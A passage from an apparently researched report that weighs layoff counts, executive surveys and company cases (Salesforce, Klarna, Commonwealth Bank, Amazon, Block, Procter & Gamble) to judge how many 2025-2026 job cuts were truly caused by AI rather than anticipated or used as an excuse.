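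Employers might also have begun to blame AI for cuts they would previously have explained in vaguer terms. Announced cuts attributed to economic conditions, restructuring or cost-cutting fell by 35%, from about 41,500 a month in January to October 2025 to about 26,900 a month in January to August 2026. Without the 50,437 cuts attributed to cost-cutting in October 2025, the fall is 26%. But cuts attributed to closures of shops, offices and plants, which are hard to pass off as AI layoffs, fell by 29% over the same periods. So there is no clear sign that employers relabelled cuts as AI on a large scale. It remains possible, because the vague categories might have grown if nobody had begun to blame AI.

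Some job losses are not counted at all, whether under AI or any other reason. According to CME Group, the count misses jobs that employers cut in small batches over a longer time. It also misses jobs that employers quietly leave empty when people quit, as may be happening at the many companies in Forrester's survey that had slowed hiring. Those vacancies could be counted if an employer publicly announced that it was scrapping them.

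The undercount could grow. Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulation of AI layoffs develops, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track.

### Cuts that don't belong in it

AI washing makes the count too high. Andy Challenger said in July 2026 that companies had gone from hedging to "aggressively citing" AI. If so, the count now includes more of the AI cuts that companies would previously have hidden, but also more AI washing. Both raise the published figure, and the announcements alone don't show how much each contributes.

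Forrester's nine-in-ten figure cannot be used to reduce the 142,393 job cuts to about 14,000, because it described client conversations rather than jobs and predates most of these cuts.

Overcounting and undercounting may partly cancel out. If half of the cuts attributed to AI in 2026 had a different main cause, the total includes about 71,000 jobs that it shouldn't. But employers announced another 550,117 cuts for other stated reasons. If AI was the main cause of 13% of those, the total also omits about 71,000 jobs that it should include, and the published figure is about right. If AI was the main cause of only 2% of them, the correct total is about 82,000.

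Both percentages are invented because Challenger's data provides no basis for estimating either one. Estimating the first would require finding out what AI had been installed at the companies that blamed AI for job cuts, or at least what their managers admit when they are not addressing investors. The second is harder to estimate because researchers have little reason to ask about AI at an employer that hasn't mentioned it.

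## What do executives say when asked whether AI is doing the work?

Executives surveyed by researchers mostly say that AI has not changed their companies' headcount. In one survey, however, 60% reported cutting jobs because they expected AI to do the work later, and only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use. The largest surveys date from the weeks around the end of 2025, roughly when Gownder wrote that nine in ten clients had nothing ready. Executives had little reason to exaggerate AI's role in these surveys, because the researchers publish only totals.

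### Cuts ahead of the AI

Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives in December 2025, and Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* quotes the results. In anticipation of AI, 39% had made low to moderate job cuts, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large cuts related to "actual AI implementation".

*Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), the Return on AI Institute's press release for the full report, gets the figure in its title by dividing 60% by 2%. But the 60% includes companies that made small cuts in anticipation of AI, while the 2% counts only those that made large cuts because of AI already in use. Among large cuts alone, anticipation was about ten times as common a reason as implementation. The published figures leave out companies that made small cuts because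 of AI in use. The four published shares add up to 91%, so if each executive could give only one answer, at most 9% of companies made such cuts. Anticipatory cuts would then still be more than five times as common as cuts due to AI in use.

Some of the 60% may only have planned job cuts. Work Forward's quotation refers to cuts that companies had "already" made, but HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the report as referring to "actual or planned" reductions. The press release adds that nearly 90% of organisations had "reduced or frozen hiring" in anticipation of AI. That figure seems to be the sum of 39%, 21% and 29%. If so, it includes the companies that cut jobs and does not mean that nine in ten had stopped hiring.

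When asked which type of AI was most valuable to them, 50% of the executives named analytical AI, such as forecasting systems, 40% named rule-based automation, 9% named generative AI and 2% named agents, according to ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet*. The 2% of companies that made large cuts because of working AI may therefore include some that replaced people with older kinds of software.

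Davenport and Srinivasan founded the institute, an advisory firm. The report, sponsored by the AI training company Scaled Agile, recommends more training and warns against cutting jobs too early. Like Forrester, the people giving this warning sell a solution to the problem, but they at least published numbers.

This is the only survey discussed here that separates layoffs made in anticipation of AI from those in which a deployed system already does the work. It is less useful for detecting AI washing. A manager who wanted to save money and used AI as cover would probably also choose "in anticipation of AI", since the other answer requires a system the company doesn't have. A manager who cut jobs to pay for AI elsewhere in the business might give the same answer.

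### What executives tell central banks

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Three central banks and an Australian university surveyed them between November 2025 and January 2026, asking how adopting AI had "affected the number of employees in your business over the past three years". Executives could choose no impact, an increase or decrease of up to 5%, or a larger change in either direction.

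More than 90% chose no impact. The share was 95% in Germany, 89% in both the United States and Britain, and 81% in Australia. An Atlanta Fed version of the paper instead gives "more than 80 percent" for firms with no impact on either employment or productivity. Both figures can be right if the lower one counts only firms that reported no impact on either.

To estimate the average effect, Yotzov and colleagues counted each small change as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%. They estimated that over three years AI had reduced employment by 0.14% in Britain and 0.09% in the United States, and had slightly increased it in Germany and Australia. The US reduction would be roughly 110,000 of about 125 million jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 72,000 job cuts attributed to AI from 2023 to 2025, which is the same order of magnitude. The comparison is loose because the survey-based estimate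 includes jobs that companies never filled, subtracts jobs that AI created, and counts a firm that shrank by 1% as if it had shrunk by 2.5%.

The same executives expected AI to have a much larger effect on employment over the next three years. About 26% predicted that it would reduce their workforce, and the average forecast was a fall of 0.7%, or 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. The average forecast was a fall of 1.2% in the United States and 1.4% in Britain, where executives had predicted only 0.8% early in 2025. British executives who expected a reduction said about two thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people, so most of these losses would not appear in layoff announcements.

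About 3,000 US employees answered the same questions in December 2025 and disagreed with their bosses. On average, they expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives decide on the cuts, so their forecasts are probably a better guide to what companies intend, though not necessarily to what AI will be able to do.

A revised version of the paper appeared in the autumn. According to Orrell (2026), who summarised it in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* in October, 78% of firms used AI, up from 69% in the March version, but executives still reported a net effect on employment close to zero over three years. More than 40% expected AI to increase or reduce their employment.

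### Half a million jobs

The US estimate that drew the most attention comes from Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. In late 2025, they surveyed 734 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, through Duke University, two regional Federal Reserve banks and several professional networks. They asked how much AI had changed employment at each company in 2025 and how much it would in 2026.

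Executives reported that AI had barely changed the size of their workforce in 2025, with an average fall of 0.01% at both large and small companies. For 2026, companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.70%, while smaller ones expected it to add 0.08%. Weighted to represent the whole economy, the forecasts imply 501,836 fewer jobs in 2026, or just under 0.4% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of about 262,000 to 741,000. More than three quarters of the expected loss is in finance and high-skill services. In manufacturing, construction and low-skill services, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out zero loss.

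*CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) compares the half a million jobs in the CFOs' forecast with the roughly 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025. But the forecast is of a net change in employment, which includes vacancies that stay empty, while the 55,000 were announced job cuts. The CFOs estimated that AI had reduced employment by only 0.01% in 2025, which is about 12,500 of 125 million jobs. They were therefore forecasting a roughly 40-fold increase, from a very small base.

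If a third of the expected losses came from existing employees leaving, as the British firms predicted for their own cuts, that would be about 167,000 people in 2026 (confidence interval 87,000 to 247,000). By the end of November, employers had announced 142,393 cuts that they attributed to AI. That total is compatible with the CFOs' forecast but doesn't confirm it, because some of the cuts will take years and AI may not be the real reason for others.

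Angelo also wrote that 44% of the CFOs planned AI-related job cuts, which overstates their answers. The researchers asked which "roles and responsibilities" AI would replace. Half the companies answered none, 6% were unsure, and 44% named something. A company could name data entry, for example, without dismissing anyone. Even so, the companies that named something reported small AI-related falls in employment on average, while those that answered "none" reported small rises.

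The CFOs' spending plans suggest that a typical company was paying for access to general tools rather than building a system to take over a department's work. The median large company expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median small one $12,500. Most of the money was for running costs such as subscriptions, services and training. Immature technology was among the main reasons companies gave for not investing.

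Gartner examined layoffs instead, and found that productivity gains from AI accounted for under 1% of those it studied in the first half of 2025. This measure is strict because it counts only layoffs where AI had already saved enough work to make people redundant. The result fits the very small effect CFOs reported for the year, but it is the oldest of these findings and does not cover layoffs in 2026.

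### Newer answers from the Fed's regions

Some regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have asked local businesses about AI more recently. The New York Fed surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey in August for *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). Of the service firms that used AI, 4% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier. No manufacturers had done so in either year.

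The increase is larger if we include firms that don't use AI. The share of service firms using it rose from 40% to 61%, so the share of all service firms making AI layoffs went from about 0.4% to 2.4%. Rounding makes the exact ratio unreliable, but AI layoffs became more common between the two surveys. Hiring changed less. Among service firms using AI, 15% hired fewer people because of it and 13% hired more. Just over a third had retrained workers.

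Texas executives answered a broader question about whether AI had changed their need for workers, which also covers jobs left unfilled. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), from May, 10% of 203 firms using AI said it had reduced their need for workers, and 76% reported no impact. The share reporting a reduced need was 8% in the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2025), from December. With about 200 firms in each survey, the two-percentage-point difference could easily be chance.

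More recent reports suggest the effect is spreading. According to *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026), the Federal Reserve's October field report described AI as starting to reduce employment in five of the Fed's 12 districts. Such reports draw on conversations with business contacts, so they can show a change early but give little idea of its size.

Executives have usually predicted more job losses from AI than they later reported. Quartz's *Fed finds AI isn’t rapidly replacing jobs yet* reported that 13% of AI-using service firms in the New York Fed's 2025 survey expected AI to influence layoffs within six months. About the same share had expected this the year before, but in 2025 only 1% said they had made such layoffs in the previous six months. The bank asks about the previous six months only once a year, so it would miss any layoffs in the six months after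 each forecast. That could explain the whole gap only if many firms made AI layoffs in the autumn and winter and then largely stopped.

*The state of AI in 2026* (2026), by the consulting firm McKinsey, found a smaller gap between expected and reported job losses. 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's total employment in the coming year, up from 32% in the previous survey. That 32% was about double the share who now reported a decline, which implies that about 16% had seen one. If the CFOs overestimated AI's effect on jobs to a similar degree, the true loss for 2026 would be nearer 250,000 jobs than 500,000. But their forecasts predate the models of late 2026, which might push the figure up.

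### How 60% and 10% can both be honest

Suppose the software company with 200 support workers signed its contract for an AI agent in the autumn of 2025 and cut 50 jobs in December, months before the agent was due to start work. That month, its chief executive could honestly have told Davenport and Srinivasan that the company had cut staff in anticipation of AI, and also chosen "no impact" when a central bank asked how adopting AI had affected the number of employees, because the company had not yet adopted the agent.

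An executive could report "no impact" on headcount even after the AI agent started work. If the company dismissed 50 support workers and hired 50 engineers to work on AI, its headcount would not change. In the CFO survey, a CFO whose company cut 50 support jobs from a workforce of 10,000, or 0.5%, could also answer "little to no change", because the next option starts at a fall of 1%.

| Survey | When executives answered | Reported so far | Kinds of AI layoff it would include |
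|---|---|---|---|
| Davenport and Srinivasan | December 2025 | 60% cut jobs in anticipation; 2% made large cuts because of AI in use | Deployed AI and anticipatory layoffs, separately; cuts to fund AI or with AI as an excuse may count as anticipatory |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Over 90% saw no effect on employment | Deployed AI; anticipatory layoffs only if executives treat them as an effect of adoption |
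| Baslandze and colleagues | Near the end of 2025 | Average fall of 0.01% in 2025 | Deployed AI, after subtracting jobs that AI created; the 2026 forecast may include anticipatory layoffs |
| Dallas Fed | May 2026 | 10% of AI users needed fewer workers | Deployed AI, including jobs left empty |
| New York Fed | August 2026 | 4% of AI-using service firms made AI layoffs | Deployed AI and probably some anticipatory layoffs |

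The surveys also sampled different companies. In Davenport and Srinivasan's sample, 90% of organisations reported a moderate amount or a great deal of value from AI, while only 69% of firms in Yotzov and colleagues' sample used AI at all. This difference explains only a small part of the gap. Even if every firm that reported an employment effect to the central banks used AI, only about 14% of AI users had seen one, which is still far below 60%.

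Company size matters too, as the CFOs' forecasts show. Fortune's *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (2026) reports that Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, and 80% of those piloting AI or autonomous technology reported workforce reductions. However, Yotzov and colleagues gave companies with more employees more weight in every country except Australia. Large employers therefore already dominate their results, so size cannot explain most of the difference between their findings and Davenport and Srinivasan's either.

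A broadly worded question can get almost any share of executives to agree. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reported that 99% of chief executives surveyed by the consulting firm Mercer expected AI and automation to cause at least some reduction in headcount within two years. The chief executive of a company with 50,000 employees could truthfully agree if they expected a warehouse robot to eliminate one job.

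The surveys may also differ in who answers them. The US and British central-bank surveys recruit executives by telephone, check their positions and pay them nothing. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which impostors made up as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of narrow groups. The Return on AI Institute's press release does not explain how it found its 1,006 executives, so it is harder to judge how well their answers represent other companies.

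The difference between expecting AI to do the work and seeing it do so probably explains most of the gap. The same difference appears within the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, where the sample and method are constant. Over 90% of firms reported no effect on employment over the past three years, while 63% expected none over the next three.

### How well this fits Forrester's nine in ten

In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 23% of companies had made large cuts linked to AI, including 21% that had made them in anticipation of AI. That is 91% of the companies that made large cuts, close to Gownder's nine in ten. Unlike Gownder's companies, those in the survey had not selected themselves by calling Forrester for help. If we include small cuts, the share is between 85% and 97%, depending on how many companies made small cuts because of AI that worked. This assumes that each company gave one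 answer.

The survey therefore supports Gownder's claim that companies were cutting jobs before they had AI to do the work. It gives less support to the claim that companies laid people off for financial reasons and blamed AI. Taken at their word, most of these executives cut jobs expecting AI to take over the work. S&P Global (2026) concludes from its own research that other factors were often at least as important as AI in recent headcount reductions, but a company can have a financial motive and still sincerely expect AI to replace the staff.

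The central-bank surveys are weaker evidence for Forrester's warning than their headline numbers suggest. Gownder's claim is about companies that cut jobs and cite AI, which most firms have never done. Even if every company that announced AI layoffs had excellent AI systems, nine in ten firms could still report no effect, because those companies would be in the remaining tenth. The surveys show that AI had replaced few workers across the economy by early 2026, but they cannot show whether a particular company that blamed AI was telling the truth.

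The Texas survey from May 2026 comes closer to measuring Forrester's standard of a mature, vetted application. About 26% of the AI-using firms were still testing or piloting their tools, and at another 52% only a small share of employees used them regularly. Many employees used AI regularly at 43 firms, and 27 of those, or about 13% of all AI-using firms, had integrated it into their core business. Even 13% is a generous estimate of the share that had AI capable of taking over a job.

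There were exceptions, some at the time of Gownder's remark. A Texas vehicle dealer told the Dallas Fed in December 2025 that AI had been "a success replacing workers" who followed up with customers about sales and servicing. By May, a professional services firm had deployed an AI agent for customer support. Both comments describe AI doing the kind of work that Forrester's clients wanted to automate, though neither shows how many jobs disappeared.

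Executives gave most of these answers before the stronger models of late 2026 were available. The New York survey from August, the newest one here with a figure for actual AI layoffs, already shows an increase from the previous year. Some companies that cut jobs in anticipation of AI may now have the software they were waiting for.

None of these surveys compares what a company tells researchers with what it tells the public. Yotzov and colleagues already match British firms' answers to their published accounts, and could in principle match them to layoff announcements. If a company publicly blamed AI for job cuts but told the Bank of England that AI had had no impact on its workforce, that would be much better evidence of anticipatory layoffs or AI washing than any average. The alternative is to find out what AI companies were using when they publicly cited it as a reason for layoffs.

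## What was running at the companies that cited AI?

Salesforce and Klarna had AI systems answering large numbers of customers when their chief executives said they needed fewer people. Commonwealth Bank of Australia also had a voice bot in service, but the bank reversed its job cuts within weeks because it still needed the staff. Block had AI tools that helped its programmers, but its cuts went far beyond programming jobs. Amazon did not name a system that could do the jobs it eliminated. Procter & Gamble's plan depends on automation it expects to install by 2030.

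These six cases were chosen because they are well known, not at random, so they cannot confirm or refute Gownder's nine-in-ten figure. But unlike the surveys, they make it possible to compare the number of jobs a company cut with the amount of work its AI had taken over.

### Salesforce

At the end of August 2025, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the sales and customer service software company Salesforce, said on a podcast that the company had cut its support team from 9,000 people to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". He credited Agentforce, the company's AI agent product. According to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*, Agentforce and human staff had each held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, who were about equally satisfied with both.

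Agentforce was past the pilot stage. Salesforce first offered it to a small group of customers on its help website, then raised its workload from 126 conversations a week to 45,000, as VentureBeat reported. A gradual launch lets a company find mistakes while few customers see them, which is close to what Forrester means by "vetted".

It is harder to tell how much of 4,000 people's work the agent had taken over. VentureBeat also reported, in mid-2025, that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases by only 5%. If staff would otherwise have handled all 1.5 million of its conversations, Agentforce would have halved their workload, and a 44% smaller team would be about right. Customer growth could hide part of a reduction that large, but hardly so much of it. Most of the conversations were therefore probably with customers who would otherwise have searched the help pages or given up.

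Support costs also fell by less than headcount. TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* put the drop in costs at 17% since the start of 2025. Shrinking the team by 44% should have saved far more, unless many of the 4,000 had only just left or had been among the cheapest staff.

Salesforce has since described the cut in several ways. Within days of the podcast, it told journalists that it had moved hundreds of people into sales, professional services and customer success, according to *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025). A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company no longer needed to "actively backfill" support engineers, meaning it did not replace those who left. Salesforce later wrote in an article that the team had shrunk "through attrition and redeployment". By April 2026, LatestLY was reporting that the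 4,000 roles had been part of a planned redeployment, mainly from support to sales.

That last version is hard to reconcile with the others. VentureBeat reported that 500 engineers were redeployed, and Salesforce (2026) again wrote of "hundreds" in the same month as the LatestLY report. If 500 people changed jobs within the company, some 3,500 others left, or almost 40% of the original team. Benioff did not say how long the decline took. Ordinary turnover could explain a decline over several years, but much of that decline would then have come before Agentforce.

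Mitchell quotes a former employee who wrote on LinkedIn that the AI was "not ready for primetime". Critics also pointed to ServiceNow, a rival software company that had kept its headcount steady although AI handled 75% of its support queries. Managers therefore still have a choice about staffing even when an AI agent is capable, and Salesforce had other reasons to save money. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) notes that the company's revenue growth had been below 10% for six straight quarters before it picked up. Salesforce was also hiring in sales. And because it sells Agentforce, the claim that the product does the work of 4,000 people is good advertising.

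The evidence that Agentforce does regular work has since become stronger. *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026) reported in May that it had handled 4 million inquiries in 15 months, twice as many as human staff, so its share had risen from half to two thirds. Its success rate is less clear. VentureBeat gave its resolution rate as 84% in mid-2025, but Salesforce's articles from 2026 put it at 63%. Customers may now be bringing it harder questions, or Salesforce may have changed how it counts resolutions. In June, Salesforce (2026) announced it would pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, a company whose AI agent specialises in customer service. Benioff said Fin would complement Agentforce, so Salesforce evidently saw room for improvement.

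Salesforce has also kept laying people off. Early in 2026 it cut just under 1,000 roles, some of them on the Agentforce team, according to Semjonova (2026), in *Salesforce Lays Off Nearly 1,000 Employees in Early 2026 Cuts*. In August it announced 133 more, many of them in engineering. Stan found no mention of AI in the official filings, although Benioff still credited AI with making the company more efficient. Salesforce had not said whether those cuts came from automation or ordinary restructuring. Another round followed in November, and Kanchwala (2026), in *'To Say I'm Gutted Is An Understatement'*, reported that Salesforce had not disclosed its size.

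Salesforce is not in distress. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 13%. Informatica, a data management company Salesforce had bought, contributed $470 million of that. Without it, revenue would have grown about 8%.

Salesforce therefore passes Forrester's test for part of the cut. It had a tested AI agent doing regular work before Benioff spoke, but the 5% fall in cases is too small to explain the 44% fall in staff.

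### Klarna

People often cite Klarna, a Swedish payments company, as proof that AI layoffs backfire. Salesforce's article on its own workforce, for example, makes the misleading claims that Klarna replaced 700 customer service employees with AI and that it hired humans again less than a year later.

Klarna launched an AI assistant in February 2024, using technology from OpenAI. It held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time agents, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*. The 700 was an estimate of workload, not dismissals. Outside contractors did much of Klarna's customer service, and PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company still outsourced work to a "few thousand human agents" in May 2025. By then the assistant did the work of 800 agents, about a fifth of the total workload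 if "few thousand" means 3,000.

Most of the assistant's conversations must have been simple, because 700 agents each working 160 hours a month would have less than three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Gergely Orosz, who writes about the technology industry, tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited Klarna's help documents accurately and soon passed him on to a person. He called it "basically" a filter in front of customer support (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Such a filter can still save a lot of work if enough customers only want to know when their payment is due.

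Klarna's own workforce shrank from 5,527 people in 2022 to 2,907 in late 2025, mostly because the company did not replace people who left, according to Customer Service Manager's *Klarna Credits AI for Halving Workforce While Boosting Staff Pay*. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, credits AI for this. But Klarna had already laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The assistant's success is also weak evidence that AI could do the work of the 2,620 employees who left, because contractors did so much of the customer service. Klarna also used AI in marketing and internal processes, but has published no comparable workload figure for them.

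In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, which had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Ivanova reports that this famous reversal had so far produced two freelance agents, in a trial that let people choose their own hours. Klarna hoped such freelancers would eventually replace its contractors' staff, so the plan was partly to replace some human agents with others. Elsewhere in the company, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left. Mitchell mentions reports that it had also assigned people from marketing, engineering and legal to answer the phone, which suggests that for a time it had too few support staff.

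The assistant took on more work after the reversal. By November 2025 it did the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Female Invest's *Klarna Had a Good Quarter. So Why Did the Stock Fall?* gives the company's figure as 1,000 agents in August 2026. These are Klarna's own estimates, but an increase is the opposite of what one would expect if the AI had failed.

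Klarna's finances have also improved. The company reported that revenue had risen by 104% since the end of 2022 while headcount fell by 49%. In Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), revenue was up 27% on a year earlier and the company made a profit of $9 million. But City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* reported in May 2026 that the shares had lost nearly 70% since the company's listing in September 2025, and they fell again in August after Klarna lowered its forecast for the value of purchases it would process. Klarna blamed the lower forecast on exchange rates and weak German retail sales, so the share price is a poor measure of the assistant's performance.

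Klarna had a mature application for routine customer service, and passes Forrester's test there. It doesn't follow that AI replaced half of its employees.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told staff it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot was answering calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls reaching staff by 2,000 a week.

By the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week, the bot had not taken over the work of 45 people. That is about 44 calls a week for each job, or nine a day. Those calls would fill a 38-hour week only if each lasted about 50 minutes, and a bot is unlikely to have started with the longest calls.

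Staff also disputed that calls were falling. Their union, the Finance Sector Union, said call volumes were rising, the bank was offering overtime and team leaders were answering the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On 21 August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 jobs were not redundant. The staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles at the bank or leave with a payout.

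The bank had just reported a record annual profit of more than A$10 billion, so poor results were not the reason for the cut. The union accused it of disguising job cuts as innovation. That may be right, but managers may instead have misread early results from the bot, and neither the announcement nor the reversal shows which happened.

The voice bot was live before the announcement, so the bank was further along than the clients Gownder described, who "haven't even started". It still fails Forrester's test, because it could answer some calls but wasn't ready to fill in for 45 people. The mistake came to light quickly because the people whose jobs were at risk could compare the bank's claim with the calls they were answering. Few outsiders have comparable evidence about Amazon or Salesforce.

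### Amazon

Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, together about 9% of its roughly 350,000 corporate employees.

Amazon's statements about AI's role in its job cuts were inconsistent. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that efficiency gains from AI would reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years. In the October layoff announcement, Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, wrote that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that Amazon needed fewer layers of management to move quickly. Many people took this to mean that AI was behind the layoffs. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cut was "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed it to culture. Galetti's January announcement again emphasised layers and bureaucracy.

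Neither announcement named a system that would take over the eliminated jobs. Amazon certainly used AI. Jassy's June message mentioned more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications "in progress or built", a count that combines finished and unfinished systems. He had given a more specific example in 2024, when he said that Amazon's coding assistant had saved the equivalent of 4,500 years of developers' work by upgrading old software. Even if that estimate is right, the upgrade was a one-time job, much of which Amazon might otherwise have postponed, so the estimate cannot show that the company needed 30,000 fewer people in every later year.

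Amazon's layoffs had other likely causes, including its hiring during the pandemic. Its total workforce, including warehouses, doubled from about 800,000 at the end of 2019 to 1.6 million at the end of 2021. The company then cut 27,000 corporate jobs in 2022 and 2023, so it had been reversing that hiring for years before it mentioned AI in announcing layoffs. Revenue grew 13% in the third quarter of 2025, so sales were not weak.

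Amazon was also spending heavily on AI. In February 2026 it said it would invest about $200 billion that year, mostly in data centres and other infrastructure, up from about $131 billion in 2025. Its shares fell by about 6% the next day. The layoffs could have paid for only a small part of the planned investment. If each job cost $200,000 a year, cutting 30,000 of them would save $6 billion a year, or 3% of the total. The savings might still have reassured investors that Amazon was controlling its costs.

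Amazon fails Forrester's test, though by October 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was not claiming otherwise. If his explanation to investors was accurate, the references to AI made an ordinary reorganisation sound like something else.

### Block

Block owns the payment services Square and Cash App. On 26 February 2026, about a month after Gownder's post, its co-founder Jack Dorsey announced that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Dorsey wrote that the business was strong and that "intelligence tools" combined with smaller teams allowed a new way of working. Block's shares rose about 17% the next day. If Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed all of Block's cuts to AI that month, they made up about a third of the 12,304 cuts it counted under AI in January and February.

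Unlike Amazon, Block could point to AI that its employees were using every day. It had released Goose, an AI agent that writes and runs code, in January 2025. Its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told investors in February 2026 that engineers were shipping over 40% more code per person than in September.

This is real evidence, but it doesn't support a cut of that size. If each engineer produces 40% more, 71 engineers can do what 100 did, so Block could cut 29% of its engineers. That assumes the extra code is as useful as the rest and that engineers only write code. Block cut about 40% of its entire workforce, and Ahuja's figure doesn't cover lawyers, salespeople or support staff.

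Dorsey said that AI models had become far more capable in December 2025, less than three months before the layoffs, but Gownder estimates that a company needs 18 to 24 months to set up a system that takes over jobs. Programming may be an exception, because engineers can start using a better model on the day it comes out. For most of the other jobs, Block must have been relying partly on what it expected AI to do.

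Overhiring is the main rival explanation. Block's headcount more than tripled, from about 3,800 at the end of 2019 to over 12,000 at the end of 2022. Dorsey admitted that the company had hired too many people because it ran Square and Cash App as two separate organisations, but said that it had corrected this in 2024. After the layoffs, Block was still about one and a half times as large as before the pandemic. Its business was growing, however, with gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 24% higher than a year earlier.

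Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. By the end of November 2026, three months before that year was up, employers had announced fewer job cuts than in the same period of 2025, so there was no sign of a wave of layoffs. The models have improved a great deal since February, and Block may now be able to do with AI what it could not do then, but even if so, it made the layoffs before it knew that.

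### Procter & Gamble

On 19 November 2026 Procter & Gamble, the maker of Pampers and Gillette, said it would cut 20 to 30% of the jobs in its product-supply operations by 2030. Luc Reynaert, who runs those operations, announced the plan at an event for investors. According to trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), the affected areas employ 52,000 people in 35 countries. The plan would therefore eliminate 10,400 to 15,600 of those jobs. It also covers contractors, so the total could be higher.

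The plan's upper figure nearly matches the 15,790 job cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded in November for Ohio, P&G's home state. If the plan accounts for that number, Challenger counted the largest cut the plan allows, including jobs in other countries. If Challenger also attributed those cuts to AI, they made up about three quarters of its AI-attributed cuts that month.

It is doubtful whether P&G's job cuts count as AI layoffs. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) links the cuts to automation and to a long-running effort to lower supply-chain costs, under a programme called Supply 3.0. In a factory or warehouse, automation can mean robots, conveyor belts and rule-based control software as well as AI. Some of these are mature technologies that P&G could install without any recent advance in AI.

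Reynaert told investors that success depended on having workers with the skills "to scale and optimize these technologies". A company scales a technology after it has worked in some places, so P&G probably had some of the equipment running already. But the plan's end date of 2030 implies that much of it was not yet in place.

P&G also has financial reasons for the plan. According to Eastmoney's *宝洁计划到2030年削减最多30%制造和物流员工* (2026), the company faced growing pressure on prices and expected higher commodity costs to add $1.4 billion to its expenses in the current financial year. But its sales grew by 4% in the quarter to September, excluding acquisitions and currency effects, according to *trend*.

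P&G's savings target is too large to come from job cuts alone. Reynaert expected $1.8 billion in annual productivity savings by the end of the decade, partly from the smaller workforce. That would be about $115,000 for each of the 15,600 jobs, a lot for factory and warehouse work in 35 countries. Business Quarter's *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions* (2026) describes the cuts as part of a wider programme to save up to $10 billion over four financial years.

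Forrester's test is difficult to apply to a plan like P&G's. Gownder asked whether AI was ready to do the work of people a company was already replacing, but P&G has until 2030 to install the machines first. It will be following Forrester's recommendation if it cuts each job only after a machine has taken over the work, but the layoffs will be anticipatory if it cuts jobs on a fixed schedule whether or not the machines work.

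### Which kind of layoff was each?

| Company | Closest of the four kinds | Was AI ready to do the work? | What outsiders cannot determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | A deployed system does the work, for part of the cut | Partly | How many of the 4,000 jobs Agentforce made unnecessary, and how people left |
| Klarna | A deployed system does the work, in customer service | Yes, for routine questions | How much of the fall in its own headcount was due to AI |
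| Commonwealth Bank | Anticipatory, because managers acted on savings that had not arrived | No | Whether managers made a mistake or wanted an excuse |
| Amazon | An ordinary reorganisation, with AI mentioned | No system named | How much expected gains from AI and the cost of data centres influenced the decision |
| Block | Anticipatory, although programmers already used AI | Partly, for programming | How many jobs it would have cut anyway after overhiring |
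| Procter & Gamble | Anticipatory, or ordinary cost-cutting through automation | Too early to tell | How much of the automation is AI, and whether the jobs will go before it works |

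## Why would a company name AI if AI is not the cause?

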